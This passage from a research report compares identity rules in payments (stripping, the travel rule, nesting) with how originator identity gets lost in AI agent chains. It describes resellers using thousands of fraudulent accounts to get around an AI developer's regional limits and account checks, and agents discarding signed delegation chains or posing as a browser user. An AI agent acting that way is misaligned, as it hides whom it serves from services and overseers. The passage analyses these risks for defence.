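Data lost this way can usually be recovered from the records that intermediaries have to keep, but the next bank in the chain must decide what to do with the payment before it has seen those records.

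### Banks that removed names from payments

A payment in US dollars between two foreign banks usually passes through a bank in the United States, where American sanctions apply. US banks run software that checks the names in each payment against the sanctions lists and stops the payment if one matches. From the 1990s onwards, several European banks got payments for sanctioned customers past this software by removing the names first, a practice bankers call stripping.

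The US Justice Department set out the main cases in its announcements of four settlements:

| Bank | Period of the sanctions violations | Year of settlement | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lloyds TSB | Mid-1990s to January 2007 | 2009 | $350 million |
| Credit Suisse | 1995 to 2006 | 2009 | $536 million |
| HSBC | Mid-1990s to September 2006 | 2012 | $1.256 billion in forfeiture, plus $665 million in civil penalties |
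| BNP Paribas | 2004 to 2012 | 2014 | $8.97 billion |

The first three banks avoided conviction by signing deferred prosecution agreements, under which prosecutors drop the charges if the bank meets certain terms. BNP Paribas pleaded guilty. The size of each penalty doesn't reliably indicate how much stripping the bank did, partly because HSBC's penalty also covered serious failures in its anti-money-laundering controls.

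According to the Justice Department, Lloyds and Credit Suisse removed customer names, bank names and addresses so that payments would get through US sanctions filters. Credit Suisse also trained its Iranian clients to prepare payments that the filters would miss. HSBC followed instructions from sanctioned customers to leave their names out, and about $660 million in prohibited payments went through US institutions as a result. BNP Paribas moved more than $8.8 billion for sanctioned customers, mostly Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban. It removed references to them from its own messages and told other banks not to mention them.

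This went on for about a decade at three of the four banks. A filter can find only the names in the message. The American bank relied on the foreign bank to supply those names, just as bank B relies on bank A, but the foreign bank was hiding them.

HSBC also used cover payments, in which the money travels separately from the customer's payment message. At the time, the message that went with the money was an ordinary bank-to-bank transfer, the MT 202, which identified the banks but had no fields for the customers. An American correspondent bank could therefore handle a sanctioned customer's money without anyone having to delete a name.

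The Wolfsberg Group called for a better cover-payment message in 2007. Swift introduced one, the MT 202 COV, in November 2009, ten months after the Lloyds settlement and a month before Credit Suisse's. It has fields for the originator and recipient of the underlying payment, so the correspondent bank can screen both.

This fixed the problem for banks that use the new message honestly. But banks still need the plain version for their own transfers, and a correspondent cannot always tell when another bank has used it for a customer's payment. BNP Paribas kept making illegal payments until 2012, more than two years after the new message came into use.

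### False names and unread messages

A customer can also lie to the bank, which then sends a false name rather than leaving out a true one, as happens with stripping. Sometimes the company that should be checking the customer's identity encourages the lie. FATF reports that some offshore crypto service providers recruit customers in countries where the providers have no licence and advise them to disguise their location or give false information. A message from such a provider could have every field filled in and still name the wrong person.

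In June 2025, Spain's Guardia Civil, with support from Europol and three other countries, broke up an investment fraud network that had allegedly laundered about EUR 460 million from more than 5,000 victims. According to FATF, the network moved the proceeds through payment gateways and exchange accounts under different names. Whether it invented those names or borrowed them from real people, a transfer from one of the accounts could have met every data requirement without identifying the people who controlled it.

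Accurate originator data does not help either if the receiving bank does not use it. HSBC is again the best-documented example. From 2006 to 2009, its American bank put Mexico in its lowest category of money-laundering risk. The Justice Department found that, as a result, the bank failed to monitor more than $670 billion in wire transfers from HSBC's Mexican business. That is the total value of the transfers, much of it presumably legitimate.

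The HSBC settlement covered two failures in the banking group. Some of the group's staff removed names that an American filter would have caught, and its American bank did not monitor other payments it received.

### How many countries apply the rules

These cases are weak evidence about ordinary payments, because investigators look for the worst conduct. The broadest evidence comes from the FATF and its regional partners, which assess each country's laws and, separately, how well those laws work in practice.

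Most countries' laws meet the FATF standard reasonably well. In its 2022 review of 120 jurisdictions, FATF rated 24% compliant with Recommendation 16, 48% largely compliant, 23% partially compliant and 5% non-compliant. These ratings predate the 2025 revision, so countries that scored well may have to change their laws again.

A country can improve its rating by changing its rules. The Brussels Times' *Azerbaijan, Croatia, Estonia confront flaws in fighting illicit finance* reports that assessors raised Azerbaijan's ratings on seven recommendations, including the one on wire transfers, after such changes. The upgrade concerned "technical compliance", which means having the right legal framework, so it does not show that Azerbaijani banks now send better messages.

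Ratings for practice are much lower. The same FATF review gave 97% of countries a low or moderate rating for how well businesses apply measures against money laundering. In the 2024 annual report of MONEYVAL, the Council of Europe's expert committee on money laundering, only five of 33 jurisdictions had a positive rating for these preventive measures, and only one for supervision.

This contrast is only limited evidence about payment messages, because the ratings for practice cover far more, including how banks check their customers and whether lawyers and estate agents report suspicious deals. A country whose banks send flawless payment messages could still get a poor rating because its estate agents don't report suspicious deals.

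In FATF's 2026 survey, 91 of 109 jurisdictions (83%) had passed a law applying the travel rule to crypto service providers, and another 11 were working on one. But 55 of those 91 had not yet issued any findings or directives on the rule, or taken any other supervisory or enforcement action. The report's summary describes this as "almost half", although 55 of 91 is 60%.

FATF suggests that the lack of enforcement may be because many of the laws are recent, and supervisors may still be setting up their systems, helping firms fix problems or working on cases. Even so, crypto service providers in most of these countries have not yet seen their supervisor act against anyone for breaking the rule.

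The apparent rise in travel rule adoption may also partly reflect a change in which jurisdictions answered the survey. In 2025, 85 of 117 jurisdictions (73%) had a travel rule. The share was ten percentage points higher a year later, but only six more jurisdictions reported a law, while eight fewer answered the question. If 91 of 117 had reported one, the share would have been 78%, an increase about half as large.

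These answers are self-reported, and nobody has verified them independently. Another 58 of the 205 jurisdictions in the FATF's global network did not respond to the survey, and the FATF assumes that they have made no progress.

Independent assessors have been harder to satisfy. By April 2026, they had assessed the crypto rules of 149 jurisdictions, including against a requirement for preventive measures such as the travel rule. Thirteen jurisdictions met this requirement, 30 mostly met it, 51 partly met it, and 45 did not meet it. It did not apply to the other ten.

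In the survey, 83% of jurisdictions have a travel rule, but only 29% of those assessed have met or mostly met the wider requirement. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the assessments also cover customer checks and record-keeping, include a different group of countries, and contain some ratings from as early as 2020.

### MONEYVAL's survey of crypto supervision

MONEYVAL's *Practice of Using Virtual Assets, Virtual Asset Service Providers in the Laundering* (2025) covers Europe in more detail, using answers from 25 jurisdictions. By mid-2025, about 46% had put the crypto travel rule into operation. Some of the others had only just adopted the legal basis, and some were waiting to align their rules with the EU's.

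Most of the 25 jurisdictions recognise the travel rule in law, and many can punish breaches, but MONEYVAL found that penalties specifically for travel rule violations were "almost absent". It also found no suspicious transaction report that was clearly triggered by a travel rule failure, such as a missing sender's name.

MONEYVAL offers several possible reasons. The rule may be too new to have produced cases, the systems for detecting and reporting breaches may be poor, or countries may be using other laws against the same conduct. Some places have few reports anyway. Latvia's crypto service providers filed six suspicious transaction reports in 2024, 0.11% of the national total.

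Many authorities use software that traces crypto-assets across a blockchain, which can partly make up for missing messages. MONEYVAL points out that this tracing often happens after the event, while the travel rule requires providers to exchange the data automatically during a transfer. This exchange "remains limited", and until it improves, according to the report, compliance will be "more of a legal formality than a fully functional safeguard".

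### What nobody has counted

None of these surveys and ratings measures what share of payment messages contain the originator's correct name. They count laws, assess legal texts and record what supervisors have done. Firms in a country with no penalties might send excellent data because their foreign partners insist on it, while another country might impose many fines because its firms send such poor data.

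Finding out where originator data goes missing would require a sample of real payment messages. A supervisor could count the blank fields, then compare the other entries with the ordering institution's records to find altered or truncated names. Detecting false names would require independent evidence, because the institution's records would contain them too. To find unread data, the supervisor would have to examine what the receiving institution did with each message.

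Some authorities are beginning to collect data that could show how often originator information is missing. MONEYVAL recommends that countries gather specific data on the travel rule. Gibraltar's regulator, which already requires an annual return from every crypto service provider, has considered adding questions about transfers that break the rule. Latvia's supervisory arrangements include quarterly reports on crypto-asset transfers. Such reports would depend on firms disclosing their own failures, and they would be much less useful for finding false names.

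### The sunrise problem

A firm that follows the travel rule still has to deal with firms that are not yet subject to it. The crypto industry calls this the sunrise problem because the rule takes effect at different times in different countries, just as the sun rises at different times.

Suppose a customer of a Spanish crypto service provider sends crypto to a customer of an Argentine one. FATF's table of its members and the largest crypto markets shows that Spain has a travel rule and Argentina does not. The Spanish provider must send its customer's details, but the Argentine provider has no matching duty and may have no system to receive them.

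Transfers into Spain are more awkward, because crypto-assets can arrive without any information about the sender. A bank can reject a payment message before it accepts the money, but a blockchain transfer doesn't require the approval of the recipient's provider. The Spanish provider may already hold the crypto-assets by the time it notices that the sender's name is missing. It then has to decide whether to credit its customer, hold the funds while it asks questions, or try to send them back.

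The same table lists Cambodia, Colombia and Vietnam as having no travel rule for crypto-assets, while Kenya, Panama, Russia and Thailand were still introducing one. If Grace paid for her stay in crypto-assets through a Kenyan provider, the provider might have no legal duty to send her name.

Compliant firms and their governments handle this in several ways:

- They collect the data anyway. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority told firms in 2023 that if the foreign provider cannot receive the required information, they must still collect and verify it, and should store it before making the transfer.
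- They decide case by case. For incoming transfers with missing data, the British guidance tells firms to consider whether the sender's country has the travel rule before they release the crypto-assets to the customer.
- They apply stricter checks to whole countries. FATF allows a government to treat all providers from a country without effective licensing as higher-risk.
- They refuse. According to MONEYVAL, some countries forbid their providers to deal with foreign ones that are unlicensed or do not comply.

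Storing the data lets trade continue and gives investigators a record to request later, but the receiving provider still cannot screen the sender. Refusing the transfer puts pressure on the other provider to comply, but a customer who cannot send crypto-assets directly to an Argentine provider may withdraw them to her own unhosted wallet and send them on from there. The Spanish provider would then have a record of the withdrawal but might never learn where the assets went next.

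A new law in Argentina would not solve the problem by itself, since an unsupervised provider may still fail to send or read the data. Ordinary banks will soon face a similar problem, because the revised Recommendation 16 does not take full effect until the end of 2030 and countries are likely to adopt it at different times. A bank in a country that has adopted the new rules may receive payments without a date of birth from banks in countries that do not yet require one.

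## Where originator identity goes missing in agent systems

A bank that receives Grace's payment without her date of birth can see that the field is blank. When an agent books a hotel room, the request may have no field for the originator's identity, so the hotel gets no such sign that it is missing. The available measurements cover narrow questions, such as whether servers require any credential from callers and whether companies can find out afterwards who started a task. They don't show how often the originator's identity reaches the last service in a chain.

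### Servers that ask for no credentials

The best evidence on MCP comes from scans of the public internet. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used two search engines for internet-connected systems to find 28,715 candidate addresses. They sent each the message that opens an MCP session and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid reply. Two researchers reviewed a random 100 of these and found only one that was not a real MCP server.

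| What the server requires | Servers | Share | What this can reveal about the caller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,233 | 40.55% | Nothing reliable |
| A fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% | That the caller has the key |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% | Usually, which user account approved the access |

Only about 30% of the servers used the method designed to connect a call to a user's account. A fixed key can also identify a person if only that person has it, but its holder may share it with colleagues or resell access to strangers.

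Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the 40% of servers without authentication. Most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, but one was a company's customer database that let anyone who connected search more than 5,000 records.

In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested 414 servers in July 2026 and found that 91.8% lacked OAuth, a figure that would include any servers that authenticated with a fixed key instead. The comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is 69.55%. Padilla's sample was much smaller and came from a different mix of sources, including software registries and MCP directories, so the gap is not evidence that security got worse.

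The number of exposed servers is large and uncertain. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* counted 12,520 on 28 April 2026 and more than 21,000 by 6 May. Censys had started scanning only on 24 April, so much of the increase probably came from a more complete search. Internet scans also miss servers inside private company networks. In the April count, 61 servers offered tools for finding or booking travel, the kind Ana's agents might use.

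Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen* is the original account of a scan in which the security company Knostic found 1,862 MCP servers but checked only 119 by hand. All 119 listed their tools to a caller with no credentials. Discussions of agent security often give a much starker figure. Prakash, for example, writes that a scan of approximately 2,000 MCP servers found that every one lacked authentication.

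Knostic deliberately did not try to use any tools, and some of those servers might have asked for credentials if it had. Its search also favoured open servers, because it looked for ones that answered an unauthenticated greeting. The scan therefore shows that 119 servers listed their tools openly, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many MCP servers in general lack authentication.

### Shared accounts and borrowed logins

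For what happens inside companies, the main evidence is surveys. Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, reports answers that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, collected from 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Asked which identity their agents use when they act, respondents could choose more than one answer:

- 52% chose an application or workload identity.
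- 43% chose a shared or generic service account.
- 36% chose a dedicated identity for the agent.
- 31% chose a human user's identity.

An employee's login hides the agent from the log, and a shared account can hide the employee too.

Only 32% of respondents could "very clearly" distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. The survey's executive summary describes the other 68% as organisations that "cannot clearly distinguish" them, but some of these organisations can presumably do so fairly well. In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions to the underlying context or initiator, although only 25% strongly agreed.

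The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) found a lower figure in an earlier survey. Of the 285 professionals it questioned in September and October 2025, only 28% could reliably trace agents' actions to a human or system across all environments. The stricter wording may explain much of the difference. Even under that wording, a trace that ended at a piece of software would count, though it might not lead to the originator.

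Companies that sell identity software paid for both surveys and helped write the questions. The answers record what staff believe about their logs, and nobody checked the logs. Even if the figures are right, they describe organisations' own agents, whereas the records of Ana's booking would be spread over several companies that normally can't search each other's logs.

### How the identity gets lost

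A company can authenticate every caller and still lose the originator's identity. When Ana's travel agent program contacts the booking sub-agent over A2A, it makes a new request with its own credential. The two programs may use mutual TLS, in which both ends of an encrypted connection prove their identities, but Otsuka and colleagues point out that this covers only one connection. It gives the sub-agent no information about Ana or her assistant, which is one hop before the travel agent program.

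MCP servers often add another hop. Zhou and colleagues tested the OAuth setups of 119 servers (not the same 119 as Knostic's) and found that 81 connected to another service that required a separate authorisation. Such a server has to keep each user's two authorisations matched. If an attacker can mix them up, a request may run on the wrong person's account, and the final service will then record the wrong originator.

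A gateway may replace an employee's credential with a service account's, as at the company Kumar and colleagues describe, but the gateway's log still identifies the employee. Unattended jobs are harder to trace. For example, a nightly program that compiles a digest of a team's calendar logs in with a service account. No user's identity is involved at any stage, so the program's requests don't show who wanted the digest.

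The gateway was still a big improvement. Before the company had one, some teams' servers had no authentication and others used a single key for all callers. To find out who had used a tool on a given day, an investigator had to compare incompatible logs from a dozen systems.

An agent may also bypass agent protocols. Suppose Ana's assistant opens the hotel's website in her own browser, where she is already logged in. According to Loosemore, the hotel may receive the same cookies, account identity and device signals as if she were clicking. The hotel gets her name but can't tell that an agent is involved, and it has no evidence that she asked for this particular room.

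Software can sometimes recognise an agent by its behaviour. In *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), researchers sent agents built on six frameworks to a test website. Their classifier combined request timing, technical details of the connection and behaviour on the page, and distinguished agents, crawlers and humans with 100% accuracy. Real websites get a wider variety of visitors, some of which try to avoid detection.

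*Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) leaves open whether agents differ observably from both humans and traditional bots, and warns that ordinary scripts can pose as agents. It expects companies that see a large share of web traffic to have an advantage in detection, so a small hotel would probably have to buy detection from one of them.

There doesn't appear to be a reliable count of how many websites can recognise agents. Agents can make recognition easier by signing their requests under the Web Bot Auth scheme, but *FP-Agent* (2026) calls such voluntary schemes ineffective because some agents don't identify themselves. Even if a website correctly identifies the software, that doesn't reveal whom the agent is working for.

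Finally, Ana's token may expire before her agent has finished its task. The operator may then be tempted to use a permanent key, which carries no evidence of her approval. In Baron's survey, 9% of respondents reported that their agents' credentials were rarely or never replaced, and another 33% didn't know how often they were replaced.

One alternative is CIBA, an OpenID Foundation standard that sends an approval request to the user's phone and gives the agent a token once the user agrees. Otsuka and colleagues argue that this can't keep pace with autonomous agents. It would work for a single hotel booking, but a person who receives fifty requests a day may stop reading them.

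### The standard that was missing in April

In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues concluded that no production-ready standard could trace a chain of several agents back to a human in a way that every service along it could verify. They gave two reasons. No widely deployed token format carried a verifiable record of the whole chain, and services had no shared vocabulary for permissions. If one company's token allows "book_room" and the next company's allows "reservations.write", software cannot check whether the second permission is narrower than the first.

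An assessment of ten standards, regulations and guidance documents rated only one entry as available for this purpose. That entry was a pair of related standards for workload identity, which do not handle authorisation.

The conclusion still holds in December, with a qualification. RFC 8693 is a finished standard that can record every agent in a chain, but it does not require servers to do so, and the IETF drafts that would fill this gap remain unfinished. The clearest progress since April is that the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, then an individual submission, has been adopted.

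### NIST and OWASP

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is also at an early stage. It began the year with a *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). In February, its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). The paper's questions are basic: what information an agent's identity must include, whether that information should last for one task or stay fixed, and how to issue and cancel an agent's keys.

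The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the conference listing *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, and the centre has since published a summary of them. The centre still invites comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which uses "SI" (super intelligence) where the paper used "AI". The page lists a draft project description as a later step, so a company that needs to carry originator identity today has no finished NIST design to follow.

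In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines to help organisations avoid exposing access tokens to attackers. These are useful against theft, but they do not add the originator's identity to a token that lacks it.

In August, the US intelligence community's chief information officer, Doug Cossa, acknowledged that the government also had no unified system across agencies for establishing the identity of its own AI agents, PYMNTS reported in *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). His office planned to start pilots in the autumn.

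OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, includes "identity and privilege abuse" (ASI03) in its top ten risks for agents. This category covers attacks that exploit delegation chains and inherited roles. The list includes advice on reducing each risk but does not define a protocol for carrying identity.

Otsuka and colleagues, drawing partly on OWASP's work, describe two weaknesses in MCP that make investigations harder. Each tool may keep its own log with no common trail, and a tool call contains no verifiable reference to the consent that justified it. An investigator could find the log entry for a EUR 260 room and still not be able to connect it to Ana's instruction.

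### Serving agents that carry no originator data

Before any standard is ready, the hotel has to decide how to handle agents that arrive without originator data. It could refuse them all. In payments, refusal puts pressure on the sending institution, which is one response to the sunrise problem. With agents, refusal could backfire, because an agent that openly identified itself and was rejected may return through its user's browser, where the hotel would mistake it for an ordinary customer and serve it.

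Loosemore recommends preparing for agents whether or not they declare themselves. A service should check any evidence it receives. If it receives none, it should control the action with a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the person, a receipt and a way to undo the result. The hotel can apply these controls to everybody, so it doesn't need to detect agents first.

How strict the controls should be depends on what could go wrong. A hotel might reasonably do the following:

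- Show prices and free rooms to anyone.
- Accept an ordinary booking without originator data if the guest pays in advance and can cancel within a day.
- Ask for confirmation through the phone number already on file before changing an existing booking.
- Refuse a request that legally requires an identity check until the person has completed one.

These controls have gaps. An agent that operates Ana's phone may be able to answer the confirmation message itself. If Ana is a new guest, the hotel has only the contact details the sub-agent supplied, so the receipt may never reach her. A guest the hotel has barred could still book under another name. Prepayment and a cancellation period limit the damage from a bad booking, but the hotel can't use them to identify who made it.

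The hotel can still encourage agents to carry better data by offering higher spending caps and fewer confirmations to those that prove whom they act for, or at least what that person allowed. For example, if Ana's assistant sent her signed price limit with the request, the hotel could accept a booking within that limit without asking her to confirm.

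## Intermediaries that hide other parties behind them

If a hotel gives better terms to agents that prove whom they act for, some companies will be tempted to hide their real customers. A business that books rooms for hundreds of strangers could register with the hotel as a single traveller, pass an identity check and send every request in that traveller's name. Each request would then carry validly signed originator data about a real person, but not the person who wanted the room.

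Banks and crypto service providers already have this problem, which they call nesting.

### What counts as nesting

In nesting, an institution opens an account and then uses it to serve other institutions or customers whom the account provider has not checked. Ordinary correspondent banking is similar because bank B has never checked Grace, but bank B opened bank A's account for this purpose, examined how bank A checks its customers, and receives Grace's name with her payment.

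Suppose a small savings bank with no account at bank B sends its customers' dollar payments through bank A. This is nesting, because bank B has not examined the savings bank. Bank A may tell bank B about the arrangement and name the savings bank's customers in its messages. Nesting defeats the travel rule only if bank A instead hides the arrangement and presents the payments as its own.

Two other arrangements look similar. With a payable-through account, bank A's customers can instruct bank B directly. A sub-account is a division of a larger account, often with its own login. A trading firm might give sub-accounts to its own departments, which hides nobody, or to outside clients, who can then be hidden behind the firm.

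| Arrangement | Who uses the account | What the account provider can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary disclosed chain | Bank A, for its own customers | That bank A serves customers, and who sent each payment |
| Disclosed nesting | Bank A, for the savings bank and its customers | That the savings bank is involved, and who sent each payment |
| Hidden nesting | The same parties | Only the name that bank A chooses to give |
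| Payable-through account | Bank A's customers, directly | That outsiders have access, and their details if bank A supplies them |
| Sub-accounts | Anyone the main account holder lets in | Nothing about the users unless the provider asks |

Nesting can be legitimate. FATF's *Understanding and Mitigating the Risks of Off-shore Virtual Asset Service Providers* (2026), a study of crypto firms that serve customers in other countries, gives the example of a small exchange that trades through a larger one because the larger one has more buyers and sellers. A regional bank can also connect small local banks to dollar payments when no large correspondent bank would open an account for each of them.

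### How a complete message can hide the originator

Suppose Grace pays Rosa in crypto-assets through a small unlicensed platform. The platform trades through a licensed exchange, using an account it opened in the name of an employee, Peter Otieno. When Grace orders the payment, the exchange sends Peter's name, account number, address and date of birth to Rosa's provider.

The exchange checked these details when Peter signed up, and they are all correct. Rosa's provider finds no gaps, screens Peter against the sanctions lists and credits Rosa. According to the exchange's records, Peter gave the instruction, so the exchange believes it has met its travel-rule duties. Grace's name appears nowhere, and a valid signature on the message would not reveal the omission.

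This is harder to spot than stripping, which may leave a gap. Unlike with an ordinary false name, an investigator who checked Peter's passport would find nothing wrong with it. The error is assuming that the account holder is the originator, which none of the required fields tests.

Sometimes there is no message. If Grace buys crypto-assets from another of the platform's customers, the platform can record the sale in its own books while the assets stay in Peter's account. FATF warns that software for tracing crypto-assets cannot detect this kind of internal record-keeping. The licensed exchange would see no transaction either.

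### Estonia, Binance and OKX

Estonia's financial intelligence unit, the agency that analyses reports of suspicious transactions, found an offshore platform that had got into a licensed Estonian crypto service provider by posing as a private customer. The provider had signed up several clients as individuals and treated them as ordinary retail users. FATF lists the signs that they were something else:

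- They traded very frequently.
- They mixed small trades with large ones.
- Their trades followed repetitive timing patterns.
- The parties they traded with suggested that an algorithm was doing the trading.
- Their email domains contained the name of an automated trading platform.

A hobbyist with a trading program could have produced all the trading patterns. The email domains are stronger evidence, because they connected supposedly separate individuals to a business. The unit later confirmed that the business had no licence in any country. The Estonian provider presumably had those email addresses on file throughout, so it could have asked about them much earlier. The provider later lost its licence, though FATF does not link that to this case.

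At Binance, which became the world's largest crypto exchange soon after its 2017 launch, intermediaries did not need to pose as private customers. Binance recruited large trading firms, and brokers created sub-accounts under their own accounts so that their clients could trade on the exchange directly. At first, Binance did not adequately control who used these sub-accounts. Suex and Garantex, two exchanges sanctioned by the US Treasury, operated inside Binance as nested exchanges. In its settlement with the Treasury's financial crime unit, Binance agreed to stop opening anonymous sub-accounts or letting them trade.

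The same case includes something close to the reverse of nesting, with one party using several accounts rather than many parties using one. BestMixer, a service that blended crypto-assets to hide where they came from, used several Binance accounts to make thousands of transactions of between 1.9 and 2 bitcoin. Binance did not ask for identification up to 2 bitcoin.

OKX, another of the largest exchanges, went further than Binance. Until early 2024 it accepted "non-disclosure brokers", who traded for customers without giving OKX any information identifying those customers. OKX also officially blocked US customers, but its staff advised some of them on how to get around the ban with false information. In February 2025 the Seychelles company behind the exchange pleaded guilty to running an unlicensed money-transmitting business in the United States and agreed to pay more than $504 million. That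 sum covers both the broker arrangement and years of wider misconduct, including letting customers trade without any identity check from 2017 to November 2022.

The Estonian provider did not know it was serving an intermediary. Binance knew its brokers had clients but did too little to find out who they were. OKX had agreed not to be told who its brokers' clients were. Better checks on new customers might have exposed the Estonian platform, but they would have changed little at OKX, where anonymity was part of what the brokers offered.

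These cases, like the stripping cases, don't show how common the practice is. Supervisors and industry sources told FATF that a nested platform may carry far more illicit transactions than a typical retail customer while making up a small share of the host's total volume. One of the industry sources, TRM Labs, sells software for tracing crypto-assets, so it has an interest in the problem looking serious.

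### Recommendation 13

The main remedy is Recommendation 13, the FATF standard for correspondent banking. FATF also applies it when one crypto service provider (the host) opens an account for another. The host should examine the other provider much as a correspondent bank examines a respondent. That includes finding out what kinds of customers the other provider will serve through the account and whether anyone has investigated that provider for money laundering. If those customers can use the account directly, the host should also make sure the other provider has checked them and can supply their details on request, as far as privacy law allows.

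FATF considers the risk higher when the other provider is based somewhere with weak regulation, when the arrangement obscures who the customers are, or when large sums or third-party payments pass through the account.

As in correspondent banking, the host does not have to check its customer's customers. The other provider does that, even where there is direct access. But the host has to know enough to judge whether those checks are any good, and it needs a way to ask about a particular payment.

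This limit doesn't excuse the Estonian provider, which mistook its own customer, a trading platform, for a private person.

Recommendation 13 helps only once a host realises it is dealing with an intermediary, so hosts also need disclosure and monitoring. A host can require every account holder to state whether it acts for others, and payment messages have an "ultimate debtor" field for the person behind the payer. Honest intermediaries will cooperate with these measures. To deal with the rest, FATF tells institutions to look for signs of nesting, report to their supervisor any provider that seems unlicensed, and refuse to do business with it.

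Monitoring sometimes works. An Indian crypto service provider noticed and reported transfers that didn't fit where its customers lived or who they were. India's financial intelligence unit traced them to a Caribbean company that presented itself as a gambling site but was exchanging crypto-assets for ordinary money for Indian residents without a licence. India blocked access to the site. The company was hiding its business rather than posing as a retail customer, but the clues were similar to those in Estonia.

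Finding an intermediary does not always reveal the people behind it. When Spain's financial intelligence unit asked Spanish providers about certain customers, some replied that a foreign branch of the same group served those customers. The supposed branch was an independent company that only processed data, had no crypto licence and disputed the unit's right to ask. According to FATF, requests for information linked to offshore providers can take months, and up to a year in some reported cases. Recommendation 13 leaves customers' identities with the intermediary, so it depends on the intermediary answering requests for them.

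### Agents that present other people's requests as their own

An agent can hide an originator in much the same way. The travel agent program could obtain a token that names its own operator as the subject, instead of passing on the one that names Ana. In a signed chain, it could discard the blocks it received and start again with a new block 0. The hotel would see a short, valid chain that began with the travel agent program. Even a token format that protects a chain from changes cannot force an agent to reveal that an earlier chain existed.

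A hidden reseller forwards each customer's request as it arrives and claims it as its own, unlike a company that buys rooms at its own risk and resells them.

The best-documented examples involve access to AI models. The model's developer is the receiving service. The reseller has an account with the developer, and its customers' requests reach the developer under that account. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied what they call shadow APIs. An API is an interface through which one program calls another, and a shadow API sells indirect access to a company's model, often in places where the company does not offer it. They distinguish these services from openly documented ones such as Microsoft's cloud platform:

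| | Documented channel | Shadow API |
|---|---|---|
| Route to the developer's model | Public | Undisclosed |
| Credential that reaches the developer | The user's own | The intermediary's |
| Operator | A company that anyone can verify | Usually an individual |
| Regional restrictions | Respected | Bypassed |

The credential matters most for tracing the originator. A developer that receives only the intermediary's key cannot tell the intermediary's customers apart.

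Zhang and colleagues first examined the published code for papers from two leading AI conferences in 2024. Of the 92 projects that called AI models through an API, 21 used at least one shadow API. The researchers then searched other code for the addresses of these APIs, and eventually found 17 services and 187 papers that had used them. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services, and only one service had a valid company registration. Four of the services had shut down by the time the researchers finished writing.

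Since the services do not disclose their routes, nobody outside can be sure that a request reaches the advertised model. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 models offered by three of the services, and 11 failed a test designed to identify a model from its answers. Such tests are probabilistic, so a failure does not prove substitution. But the gap in quality could be very large. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right about 84% of the time through Google's own API and about 37% through the shadow APIs. A hidden intermediary can therefore prevent the developer from knowing who sent a request and the user from knowing which model answered it.

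Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how commercial resellers used large networks of fraudulent accounts to offer access to its model Claude in China, where Anthropic does not sell it. Anthropic attributed about 24,000 such accounts to campaigns by three rival AI companies to train their own models on Claude's answers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the campaign traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

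That network combined nesting with BestMixer's approach. The reseller served many customers through many accounts, so no single account had to look unusual. Anthropic says that a typical request could seem harmless on its own, and that the pattern became clear only across hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic is accusing competitors, and only it holds the records containing much of the evidence, although it reports that industry partners corroborated some of it.

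In response, Anthropic built software to detect coordinated activity across accounts and began sharing technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud companies and authorities. It also strengthened verification for the account types that fraudsters had exploited most often, such as education and start-up accounts.

### The proposed US rule for cloud resellers

Cloud providers rent out computing power, and some of their customers resell it. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed something like Recommendation 13 for this business. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would require US providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. A foreign reseller is any foreign person or company that opens a cloud account to provide the service, "in whole or in part,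 to a third party".

The duties would work like this:

1. The reseller collects each customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and the internet addresses used to reach the account. It verifies the identity of foreign customers and of the foreigners who own or control them.
2. The US provider keeps a copy of the reseller's identification procedures and reports on them to the government every year.
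3. If the provider receives evidence that the reseller is not following these procedures, it takes steps to close the reseller's account.
4. If the provider knows that the reseller has not fixed the problem, it must end the relationship within 30 days.

For most uses, the proposal relies on the reseller to hold the customer's identity, as in correspondent banking. The exception is a foreign customer who trains a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The reseller would then have to report the customer's details to the US provider, which would pass them to the government.

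It also covers deliberate ignorance like OKX's. BIS would treat a provider as knowing something if it consciously disregarded the facts or deliberately avoided them, so a provider could not escape the 30-day deadline by choosing not to ask.

A provider could correctly verify the identity of a reseller that signed up as an ordinary customer and still learn nothing about the reseller's own customers. Some commenters on an earlier outline of the rule objected more broadly that skilled attackers would get around identity checks anyway.

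The proposal does not appear to have become law. The AGORA database of AI policies lists it as not yet enacted, in an entry titled *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* that relies on a copy of the rule from March 2025. In its *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, advised the government to proceed with only the customer-identification part for the time being, and to explain more clearly what the monitoring of AI training was for.

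In November 2026, BIS (2026) issued a different rule, effective 19 November, meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around US restrictions on advanced chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power "to or for" companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The words "or for" suggest that a data centre cannot safely check only the name on its customer's account. If a company in Singapore rents the chips, the data centre needs to consider whom that company is renting them for.

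### Which remedies carry over to agents

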